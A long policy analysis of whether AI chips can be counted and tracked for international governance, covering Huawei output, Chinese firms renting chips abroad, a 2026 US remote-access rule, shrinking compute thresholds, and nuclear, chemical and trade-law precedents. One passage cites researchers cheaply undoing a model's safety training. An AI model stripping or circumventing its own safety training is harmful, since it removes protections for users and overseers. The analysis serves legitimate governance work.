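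Until recently, foreign suppliers could have counted parts to estimate roughly how many chips Huawei could make at most. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies had also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips.

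Counting foreign memory stacks is becoming less useful as a check. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity. So about two-thirds of the chips could be made without foreign memory, and the foreign stockpile is likely to run out this year.

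Forecasts of Chinese output have a poor record. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which it called "very aggressive" and double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI's central estimate for the year is now 800,000. The analysis was right that Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia, but an inspector who had relied on the earlier public estimates would have missed at least 400,000 chips.

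Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028, or about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030. The low percentage matters to an American official who wants to preserve a lead over China, but a million uncounted H100-equivalents a year would seriously weaken a treaty that limits training runs, however many chips Nvidia sells.

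Outsiders could still estimate how many chips some sites hold. From satellite images and other public evidence, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. The method works because the site is enormous. It would not reveal 5,000 Ascend chips in an ordinary office park or show when chips move from one building to another.

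A registry that included China could begin at the Chinese factories that make processors and memory, as it would in Taiwan and South Korea. It would cover Huawei's production, the chips that China imported legally, and perhaps many of the smuggled ones. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so owners who declared them would have little to fear from Chinese law. But they might fear for their suppliers. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would receive everything the technical body learned, including serial numbers that American prosecutors could use to find the smugglers. To get honest declarations, the regime would probably have to promise not to use them in old smuggling cases.

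It would also be hard to tell whether China's first declaration was complete. Estimates of smuggled chips run from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. China could declare 300,000 of these or 1.5 million, and either number would fall within that range. The difference of 1.2 million is enough for seven training runs the size of Grok 4's, and inspectors would have to find any undeclared chips by other means.

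## Whether a chip's location reveals its use

Suppose a registry listed every chip. A cloud company in Malaysia has 12,000 of them, and a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply from each one within 10 milliseconds. In March the company rents 4,000 of them to a Malaysian bank. In April the bank's contract ends, and a Chinese AI developer starts using the same 4,000 over a network connection. Every location check still passes because no server has moved.

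Trading Center, an Italian investment site, gave much the same example when Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. Location still gives export officials a rough idea of who uses a chip, since one in Shenzhen is almost certainly used by someone in China.

### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, American controls applied mostly to the hardware. Companies headquartered in China could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them. Tan (2026) gives examples in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

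A Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway from the British company Nscale, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The deal became public only because Nscale filed to sell shares in the United States, and the subsidiary's name appeared in the filing only in a supporting loan agreement.

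Estimates of the total are very uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The central estimate is about 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or roughly as much as Chinese companies owned, excluding smuggled chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and the author thinks it is probably close to the truth. The upper figure is everything that cloud companies had available to rent, so it is a poor guide to how much Chinese companies actually used.

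Chinese developers seem able to use this capacity for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of signal delays. During training, chips exchange data mainly with one another, so the developer's distance from them hardly matters. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Tan also reports an argument that individual rentals are too small to matter, since INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt a leading model but not train a new one. This is right for the largest models, as matching Grok 4's training run in 90 days would take about 64,000 B200s, or 28 times as many. But 2,300 B200s at 40% utilisation would pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about 50 days.

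In August 2026, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely, although this was generally thought to be legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model that scored nearly as high as the best American systems. A White House official had accused Moonshot of using restricted chips through an unnamed party in Thailand. By 12 November, Chinese companies were hurrying to rent more capacity abroad before the rules tightened, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026).

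### The rule of November 2026

The new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which BIS calculates for each chip and then adds up:

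TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Its TPP is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because it performs twice as many operations on half as many bits. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed the limit. ByteDance's 2,304 chips in Norway total about seven times the limit.

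The limit is low compared with what a leading developer needs. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s can do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and would take about 52 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. However, someone using them could still break the ban in MIRI's draft treaty within 90 days.

The provision on changes of use matters most for the Malaysian company. If a data centre starts using its chips to provide restricted access, BIS treats the change as a transfer, which needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that this can apply to chips already installed. So the company needs a licence when the Chinese developer replaces the bank in April, but a registry that records only sales and movements would have no entry for it.

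Data centres that were already providing this much access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), those that keep providing it without one "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a company that buys new chips every year, but less so for one that already has all the chips it wants.

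The rule has several gaps. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks videos or products, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. It also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so the Chinese developer could leave Malaysia and rent chips in Texas. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this.

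Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud services, but that the bill has not become law. The remote-access provisions of the AI Overwatch Act might provide a firmer basis. Eastland reported that they were going into the defence bill.

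BIS also says that some past rentals were already illegal. On its reading, a rule from October 2023 required a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier deals contestable. In 2025 ByteDance's subsidiary provided $24 million of Nscale's $33 million in revenue. A customer's share of revenue can differ from its share of computing power, but any provider with a customer that large now has to work out whether the customer had more than 50% of a data centre's computing power.

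Nvidia has reportedly set a similar limit. It verbally told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which relays the *Financial Times*. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, regardless of who will use the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. In the first five countries, shipments to buyers owned by American companies don't need a licence, but the suppliers must report each month which chips they sent, how many, where and to whom. These reports resemble the first entries in a chip registry.

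### What customer checks add

A chip seller has to find out who rents from the data centre and who owns those customers to show that it did not know of a forbidden use. If the data centre won't or can't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A check like this would have revealed that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary had a Chinese parent, which the chips' location in Norway could not show.

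Cloud companies also know how much computing power each customer uses, because they bill for it. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that this lets them limit a customer's use. A chip seller loses that control once the chips leave its warehouse.

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that cloud providers can tell large-scale training from ordinary use of a finished model without reading confidential data. A training run typically keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Chips that serve a finished model work in small groups, and their load rises and falls with demand over the day. The difference is less clear when a developer trains a model by having it attempt millions of tasks, because much of that work is running the model.

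The Norwegian deal shows that such monitoring can be part of an ordinary contract. Macquarie, which lent Nscale money to buy the chips, required Nscale to monitor how ByteDance's subsidiary used them and to report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations". A lender has good reason to ask for this, since a breach of export rules could leave the borrower unable to repay.

A chip count makes customer checks more useful, because comparing it with a cloud company's customer list would reveal any chips the list didn't account for.

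Customers can evade the checks with shell companies and virtual private networks, and a customer that passes can rent out its share to somebody else. The November rule covers indirect access, such as a customer training models for a Chinese company, but the data centre may not know about the arrangement. A developer could also rent 750 H100s from each of more than 200 unconnected data centres, all below the limit, to get as many chips as Grok 4's run would need. Arranging that many contracts would be slow and conspicuous, but ten or twenty would be feasible.

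Officials may still learn more when a developer rents chips than when it owns them. Tan notes that American law lets intelligence agencies collect information from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad. If a Chinese developer gives up its rented chips and builds a data centre at home with Huawei chips, American officials lose that source.

### Training runs spread over many sites

Renting from many providers helps a developer train one large model only if the separate groups of chips can work together. Chips in a training run normally sit close together because they must share their latest updates to the model every few seconds. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange a compressed summary of the changes. The sites can then be in different countries, although some computing is wasted.

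The largest claims come from China, where a computing network that opened in December 2025 connects 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. That source is a vendor's blog post, not an independent measurement. The network also relies on some 34,000 miles of optical fibre, which would make it a poor choice for a secret project.

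Training runs over ordinary internet connections have been much smaller. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model finished in late 2024, took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Its developers reported that the chips, spread over three continents, spent 83% of their time computing. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest such run so far, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4 and half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

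The loss of efficiency is unlikely to deter anyone with a reason to hide. Work that takes 10,000 chips 90 days in one building would take about 108 days at 83% efficiency and 180 days at 50%. In exchange for the delay, the developer can divide the chips among 100 sites, each with 100 chips and far too small to find by satellite.

If an owner splits 10,000 chips across 100 sites, a registry that lists only large clusters would miss all 100, but one that totals every chip by owner would still count 10,000, unless the owner also divided ownership of the chips.

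BIS has tried to address this by adding up access across "linked data centers" that work as a unified whole, including over digital links. This covers a cloud company that divides one customer's work among its own sites. It is less clear whether it covers a customer who rents from ten companies, each unaware of the others' involvement, and links the sites itself.

### Thresholds that have to shrink

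Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about threefold a year. If that continues, within a few years AI systems will be able to reach the same ability without crossing a computing-power threshold set today.

Suppose a regulator registers everyone with at least 10,000 H100s, because that many can train a model of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. After one year, a developer could train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. After three years, it would need 1/27, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. To catch that developer, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to

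10,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 370 H100s

That is about 150 B200s, or two of the racks Nvidia sells them in. The table applies the same calculation to the limit in the November rule and shows how much the result depends on the rate, which is uncertain.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over three years | 10,000 H100s becomes | 758 H100s becomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 1,250 | 95 |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 370 | 28 |
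| 5-fold | 125-fold | 80 | 6 |

At the middle rate, the BIS limit would have to fall to 28 H100s. Eight of Nvidia's B300s, which fit in one server, have about the same TPP. A rule at that level would apply to many university departments, and cloud companies would have to investigate customers who rented a single server.

A regulator has to lower the threshold only if it wants to keep a particular ability from spreading, such as the ability to help design a weapon. A regulator that wants to watch the leading developers might need to raise it instead, because their training runs keep getting larger. One threshold can't serve both purposes, so a regime would have to choose between them or set two thresholds.

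The cost of running a finished model has fallen even faster. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis that found the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell only about 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of two in that drop. The rest must come from smaller models, better software and price competition, so only part of it reflects a reduction in the computing power needed.

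### Chips that run models

Limits on training don't affect open-weight models, which developers have already trained and published for anyone to copy. According to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Training limits don't affect stolen models either, though fewer people have them.

Changing a trained model can take almost no computing power. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Counting chips could not detect such a change. He proposes building safeguards into the chips, but concedes that older hardware without them would be a problem.

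Developers have also learned to get better answers from a finished model by letting it do more computation for each question. A company with an average model and many chips may therefore get better results than one with a better model and few chips. So the computing power used to train a model is now a worse predictor of what it can do, and the number of chips available to run it is a better one.

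This is the best argument that chip counts will remain useful. An AI agent, a model that works through a task over many steps, needs computing power for as long as it runs. For each token it writes, a model performs about two operations per active parameter. With 100 billion active parameters, that is 2 × 10¹¹ operations. An H100 that spends most of its time waiting for memory, and so runs at 10% of its peak speed, could produce about

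10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 500 tokens per second

If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, one chip can run 10 agents. These are round numbers, and real systems vary widely, but the number of agents grows in proportion to the number of chips. Someone with 100 hidden chips could run about 1,000 agents. A government that wanted a million agents for surveillance or hacking would need 100,000 chips and would have to keep them powered, whereas a developer can finish a training run in 90 days and then move the chips.

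Moonshot's plans suggest how large this demand is. Tom's Hardware reports that the company held talks about renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to serve models to users rather than train them. Under the earlier assumptions, 8,000 B200s could run about 200,000 agents.

A count of chips for running models would need to weigh them differently from a count for training. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits. By arithmetic speed, they equal only 224,000 H100s. But running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 does this so quickly that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. The same chips may therefore count as 224,000 H100s for training and 1.5 million or more for running models. A registry that lists each chip's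 model would let inspectors calculate both figures.

Software improvements also weaken this kind of limit. If the computing power needed to run an agent fell ninefold in a year, the owner of 100 hidden chips could run 9,000 agents instead of 1,000. Counting chips would soon be of little help with small groups of very capable agents.

### What a count can establish

A complete count of an owner's chips gives an upper limit on what the owner could do with them, and inspectors can establish that limit without entering the data centre's computer systems. When the limit is high, the count reveals little about how the chips are used. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a large number of chips is weak evidence that their owner is building an advanced model. Many of the chips may also be idle. In an estimate based on demand, ChinaTalk assumed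 that about 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment.

| Question | What a complete count shows | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Could the owner train a model above a given size? | Yes or no, for a given period | Rented chips, if the owner uses any |
| Who is using the chips? | Only the owner or operator | Customer and ownership records |
| Are the chips training a model or running one? | Nothing | Traffic between chips, and their load over time |
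| How many agents could be running? | A rough upper limit | The model's size, and usage logs |
| Is the model dangerous? | Very little | Tests of the model itself |

If the 4,000 chips in Malaysia are H100s, the count shows that whoever rents them can do at most about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation. The bank might use them to detect fraud, or the Chinese developer might use them to train a model that exceeds the EU's threshold. The company's customer records would show which of them rented the chips, and its network logs would probably show whether that customer had trained a large model.

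## Whether rival and importing states would accept it

The records that would show who rented those 4,000 chips are in Malaysia, and foreign inspectors can read them only if the Malaysian government agrees. A chip count needs similar consent from every state that holds chips. Malaysia might agree in return for more chips, but China is building its own and would want something else.

### China's objection

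On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. It also said unnamed American experts considered Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely to be mature. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The next day the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked in a commentary how Chinese users could trust the company.

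Chinese officials may have had a commercial motive as well. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had said it would resume selling the H20 in China, where it competes with Huawei's chips, and the summons discouraged companies from buying it. Still, the Chip Security Act gave the regulator grounds to treat Nvidia's chips as suspect even though Congress had not passed it.

Some Chinese scholars object on grounds of sovereignty. In Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Yao Xu and Li Chenyao discuss the Commerce Department's draft rule on large chip orders, which the department withdrew in March 2026. They argue that location checks could bring even research institutes in Europe and Asia within reach of American regulators. They add that if American officials could also enter foreign data centres and read operating logs, Washington would increasingly treat a data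 centre on another country's soil as an American "enclave".

This objection is mainly about who does the checking, and it would lose much of its force if Chinese inspectors could count chips in the United States. China would learn a good deal, since most of the world's AI chips are there. In exchange, China would have to disclose its smuggled chips and Huawei's true output, which outsiders have underestimated before. If China is behind, it may also not want the United States to know by how much.

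### A count that both sides run

The regulator complained about hidden functions in a foreign product. Inspectors could count chips by hand and check their serial numbers without any such function, even if the chips never connect to the internet. China already admits international inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it doesn't reject foreign inspection on principle. But to guard against swapped labels, inspectors would also want each chip to cryptographically sign a message, and both governments would then have to trust the component that produces the signature.

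*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rivals could trust a security processor attached to an AI chip. The rivals could review an existing design, or develop a new one together, with each side justifying every choice. Joint development would make it harder to plant a subtle weakness that a later review might miss. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

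If the two sides couldn't work together, each could build its own processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock itself if the two processors' outputs differed, so a backdoor in only one of them would be of little use. The two sides would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps one side's nested inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost could be tolerable, for example if security came to 10% of the chip's price instead of 5%.

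Representatives of each bloc would also watch production, and a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000 would be examined. The sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one sabotaged device if there were 1,000 of them, and a chance of over 99% if there were 5,000.

Aarne and Petrie have more ambitious uses in mind than counting chips. A regime that only counted chips could use a simpler part that holds a key and answers challenges, which suspicious engineers could check more easily. A joint count could probably meet the objection about backdoors, though the hardware would not be ready for years and inspectors would have to count by hand until then. It would not meet China's objection to export controls, because Chinese officials have little reason to help run a count if the United States uses the results to deny them chips.

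### What the two governments have discussed since September 2026

Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations that month (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to start a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

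Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda before the next summit. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the two sides aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents. They can do all of this without knowing how many chips the other has.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access took effect. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned AI chips, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what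 they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

The most specific result of the talks was an understanding that a human must be involved in any major military operation, which Bessent described in a television interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Counting chips couldn't verify compliance, since a chip registry doesn't record who approves a military operation.

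The American and Chinese governments have argued publicly about chips, but there is no public record of them discussing counting chips. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but said it would not change America's decision to compete with China, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

American reluctance may be just as big an obstacle. The United States would have to open up far more data centres than China, and VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He might object less to a deal between two governments than to a new world body. He and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

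### Importing and transit states

Some states that buy or re-export chips already keep part of the record a registry would need. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. The permits give officials a list of chips that leave legally, but that list omits chips moved between buildings within Malaysia and servers falsely declared as ordinary computer parts.

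Singapore has kept more distance from American rules. Its ministers said in February 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not let companies use Singapore to evade them by deception. The fraud charges it brought that month fit this position. Prosecutors accuse the three men of lying to server suppliers about where the goods would end up, which is a crime in Singapore whatever American law requires. An international regime could likewise ask each member to make a false registry entry an offence under its own law.

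The Gulf states have accepted more conditions and received more chips. Scholars at Fudan University report that the United Arab Emirates agreed to American security terms, including removing Huawei equipment, and committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. Few other importers could invest as much. Public descriptions of the Gulf sales give little detail on how anyone checks a chip's location.

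Poorer states complain that a few suppliers decide who gets computing power. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that anyone can rent from) in only 39 countries, only 30 of which offered GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes argues that if suppliers restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels and to providers that Western rules don't cover. He would rather have an international body, somewhat like the IAEA, oversee safeguards in the chips.

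The draft rule that BIS withdrew shows how a chip count could strengthen this complaint. According to Yao and Li, applicants for more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had to disclose the data centre's purpose, its customers and the design of the models it ran. For more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. An importer might let an inspector confirm that its chips are still in São Paulo, but would reasonably object if the inspector's government could also demand a customer list and an investment.

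Other states are also likely to complain of unequal treatment, because the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States. An international registry that included those chips would be easier to defend to importing states such as Malaysia. It would also be useful to them, for example by showing which companies hold large clusters when they plan power supplies or license data centres.

### What American allies can legally do

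If tracking began as a condition of sale, other supplier states would need legal power to impose it. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that, as of early 2025, US allies could generally require export licences for listed goods, even goods that no international agreement covers. In 2023, the Netherlands used a public-security clause in EU law to control exports of chipmaking machines, and Japan used a 1949 law to control exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

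A government with licensing powers can probably start a registry, because it can ask for serial numbers and delivery addresses before it issues a licence. Tracking the chips afterwards is harder. American rules can apply to products made abroad with American technology, and no ally had a meaningful equivalent. Allies also had weaker powers to block particular buyers, and none except Taiwan had controls on advanced chips that covered all of China. If the IAIO withdrew a state's certificate, some members might need new legislation before they could stop supplying that state.

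When controls stop at the border, companies can move production across it. CSIS gives the example of Japan, which in 2019 began to require individual licences for certain chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese companies then moved production of those chemicals to subsidiaries there. A chip assembler could similarly move to a country that kept no register.

Announcing a registry a year before it takes effect would cause a different problem, because some buyers would use the year to stock up on unregistered chips. Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September. China imported $5 billion of the equipment in June and July that year, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

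Supplier states also could not rely on the Wassenaar Arrangement. All 42 members, including Russia, must agree to add an item to its lists, and the process can take up to three years. At the current rate of growth, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter would increase 16-fold in three years.

### Nuclear and chemical inspections

States have already accepted intrusive counting of their nuclear material. The IAEA began by checking the material that states declared. Under its standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, which dates from the early 1970s, each state lists its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the list with what they find. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi enrichment programme that these checks had missed, although part of it was in undeclared buildings at a site they already visited.

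The IAEA then decided to also consider intelligence from member states. Trager and colleagues write that it won these states' trust by showing the material to few staff and having them sign nondisclosure agreements, and that some states briefed only the director general and a few staff members. An IAIO could use the same methods if a government knew from a secret source that a shipment of chips had gone missing.

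In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state declares more of its nuclear activities, admits inspectors to more places at short notice and lets them take environmental samples. States may choose whether to join, and most have. Iran had applied the protocol since 2016 but stopped in 2021.

It might also be easier to start a chip regime with declared chips and widen its powers later. But inspectors found Iraq's nuclear programme before it had produced a bomb, whereas 10,000 hidden H100s could pass the limit in MIRI's draft treaty within days. With a limit that low, inspectors would need powers to look for undeclared sites before the first failure.

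States without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly to get civilian nuclear technology and partly to be sure their neighbours were not building bombs. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, but they open only some civilian sites to inspectors, and do so voluntarily. A similar exemption for the leading AI powers would defeat the purpose of a chip count, since the United States and China have most of the chips.

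The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats its members more equally and covers thousands of private plants. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. A member may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin. It must declare plants that handle more than one tonne a year of most Schedule 2 chemicals, or that produce more than 30 tonnes a year of Schedule 3 chemicals, which have large commercial uses. Members also report imports and exports, though the importer's and exporter's figures often don't match.

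Chemical companies had reasons to support the convention. It lets a plant protect trade secrets, for instance by covering equipment that inspectors don't need to see. It also restricts trade with non-members, and has banned trade with them in Schedule 2 chemicals since 2000, so a company whose government stayed out risked losing customers. These trade restrictions are the closest precedent for the IAIO's export condition.

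The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent for updating rules quickly and investigating suspected cheating. Members first agreed to change its lists of controlled chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect. A chip threshold meant to keep a particular AI ability rare might have to fall by a factor of 27 in three years. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, but apparently none ever has. MIRI's draft relies on similar inspections to find hidden clusters.

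Chips also differ physically from the materials that inspectors are used to counting:

| | Nuclear material | Listed chemicals | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical holders | Governments and power companies | Chemical companies | Cloud companies, AI developers, resellers, universities |
| Useful life | Decades or more | Until a factory uses them up | Several years |
| What remains after removal | Radioactive particles | Chemical residues | Nothing distinctive |
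| How inspectors identify it | Weight, isotopes and seals | Laboratory analysis | Serial number and private key |

Uranium enrichment leaves traces that a swab can detect even in an empty room, but a room that held 10,000 AI chips has only large power and cooling connections, which could have served other computers. Unlike plutonium, however, chips can carry individual serial numbers, so inspectors can account for each one once it is in a registry. The lack of physical traces therefore matters most for chips that were never registered.

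The number of private chip owners is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because chemical weapons inspectors already deal with private plants. Resale is harder to handle because chips, unlike chemical plants, are easy to move, and a broker can hold 2,000 of them for a week and then go out of business.

### World trade rules

An uncertified state that lost access to chips or to export markets might complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the IAIO's import and export conditions are compatible with WTO rules, which allow measures necessary to protect life or health as long as they aren't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

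To decide whether a measure is necessary, a WTO panel weighs how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. The panel then asks whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that public safety is clearly important enough, and that controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass if they actually reduced the risks.

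Tracking gives members an alternative to a complete ban on selling AI chips to uncertified states. A state that was refused chips could argue that members should have sold it chips with location checks instead. The better tracking works, the harder it is to defend a complete ban and the easier it is to defend a sale with conditions.

The appendix also relies on the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which favours rules based on international standards. The IAIO could set these standards. But in a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a standard counts as international only if the body that sets it is open to all WTO members. A few states could therefore found the IAIO on their own, but they would need to let others join on the same terms.

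The security exception lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States maintains that each state decides for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel upheld Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, but ruled that panels can judge whether there was an emergency in international relations. In December 2022 other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency grave enough to justify them.

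Trager and colleagues rely partly on the clause about emergencies but do not discuss these rulings. A general fear of future AI might not meet the panels' test, though a serious attack involving AI might. A UN Security Council resolution would provide a firmer basis, because another clause covers a state's duties under the UN Charter. However, China and the United States can each veto such a resolution.

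These rulings are hard to enforce. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, as the United States did over steel. China complained about American chip controls in December 2022, but the case seems never to have reached a panel. WTO rules are therefore unlikely to stop powerful states from adopting the IAIO's conditions, but the rules do give members good reasons to keep membership open and to hold their own companies to the same rules.

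### Chips in exchange for being counted

The main reason for importing states to accept tracking is access to chips that they can't easily get elsewhere. Suppose a Brazilian company wants 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which cost $250 million at $25,000 each. If untracked Huawei chips with the same computing power cost $400 million, including the extra electricity, the company saves $150 million by accepting tracking. If the Huawei chips cost only 5% more, it saves $12.5 million, and might choose to pay that to avoid American inspectors.

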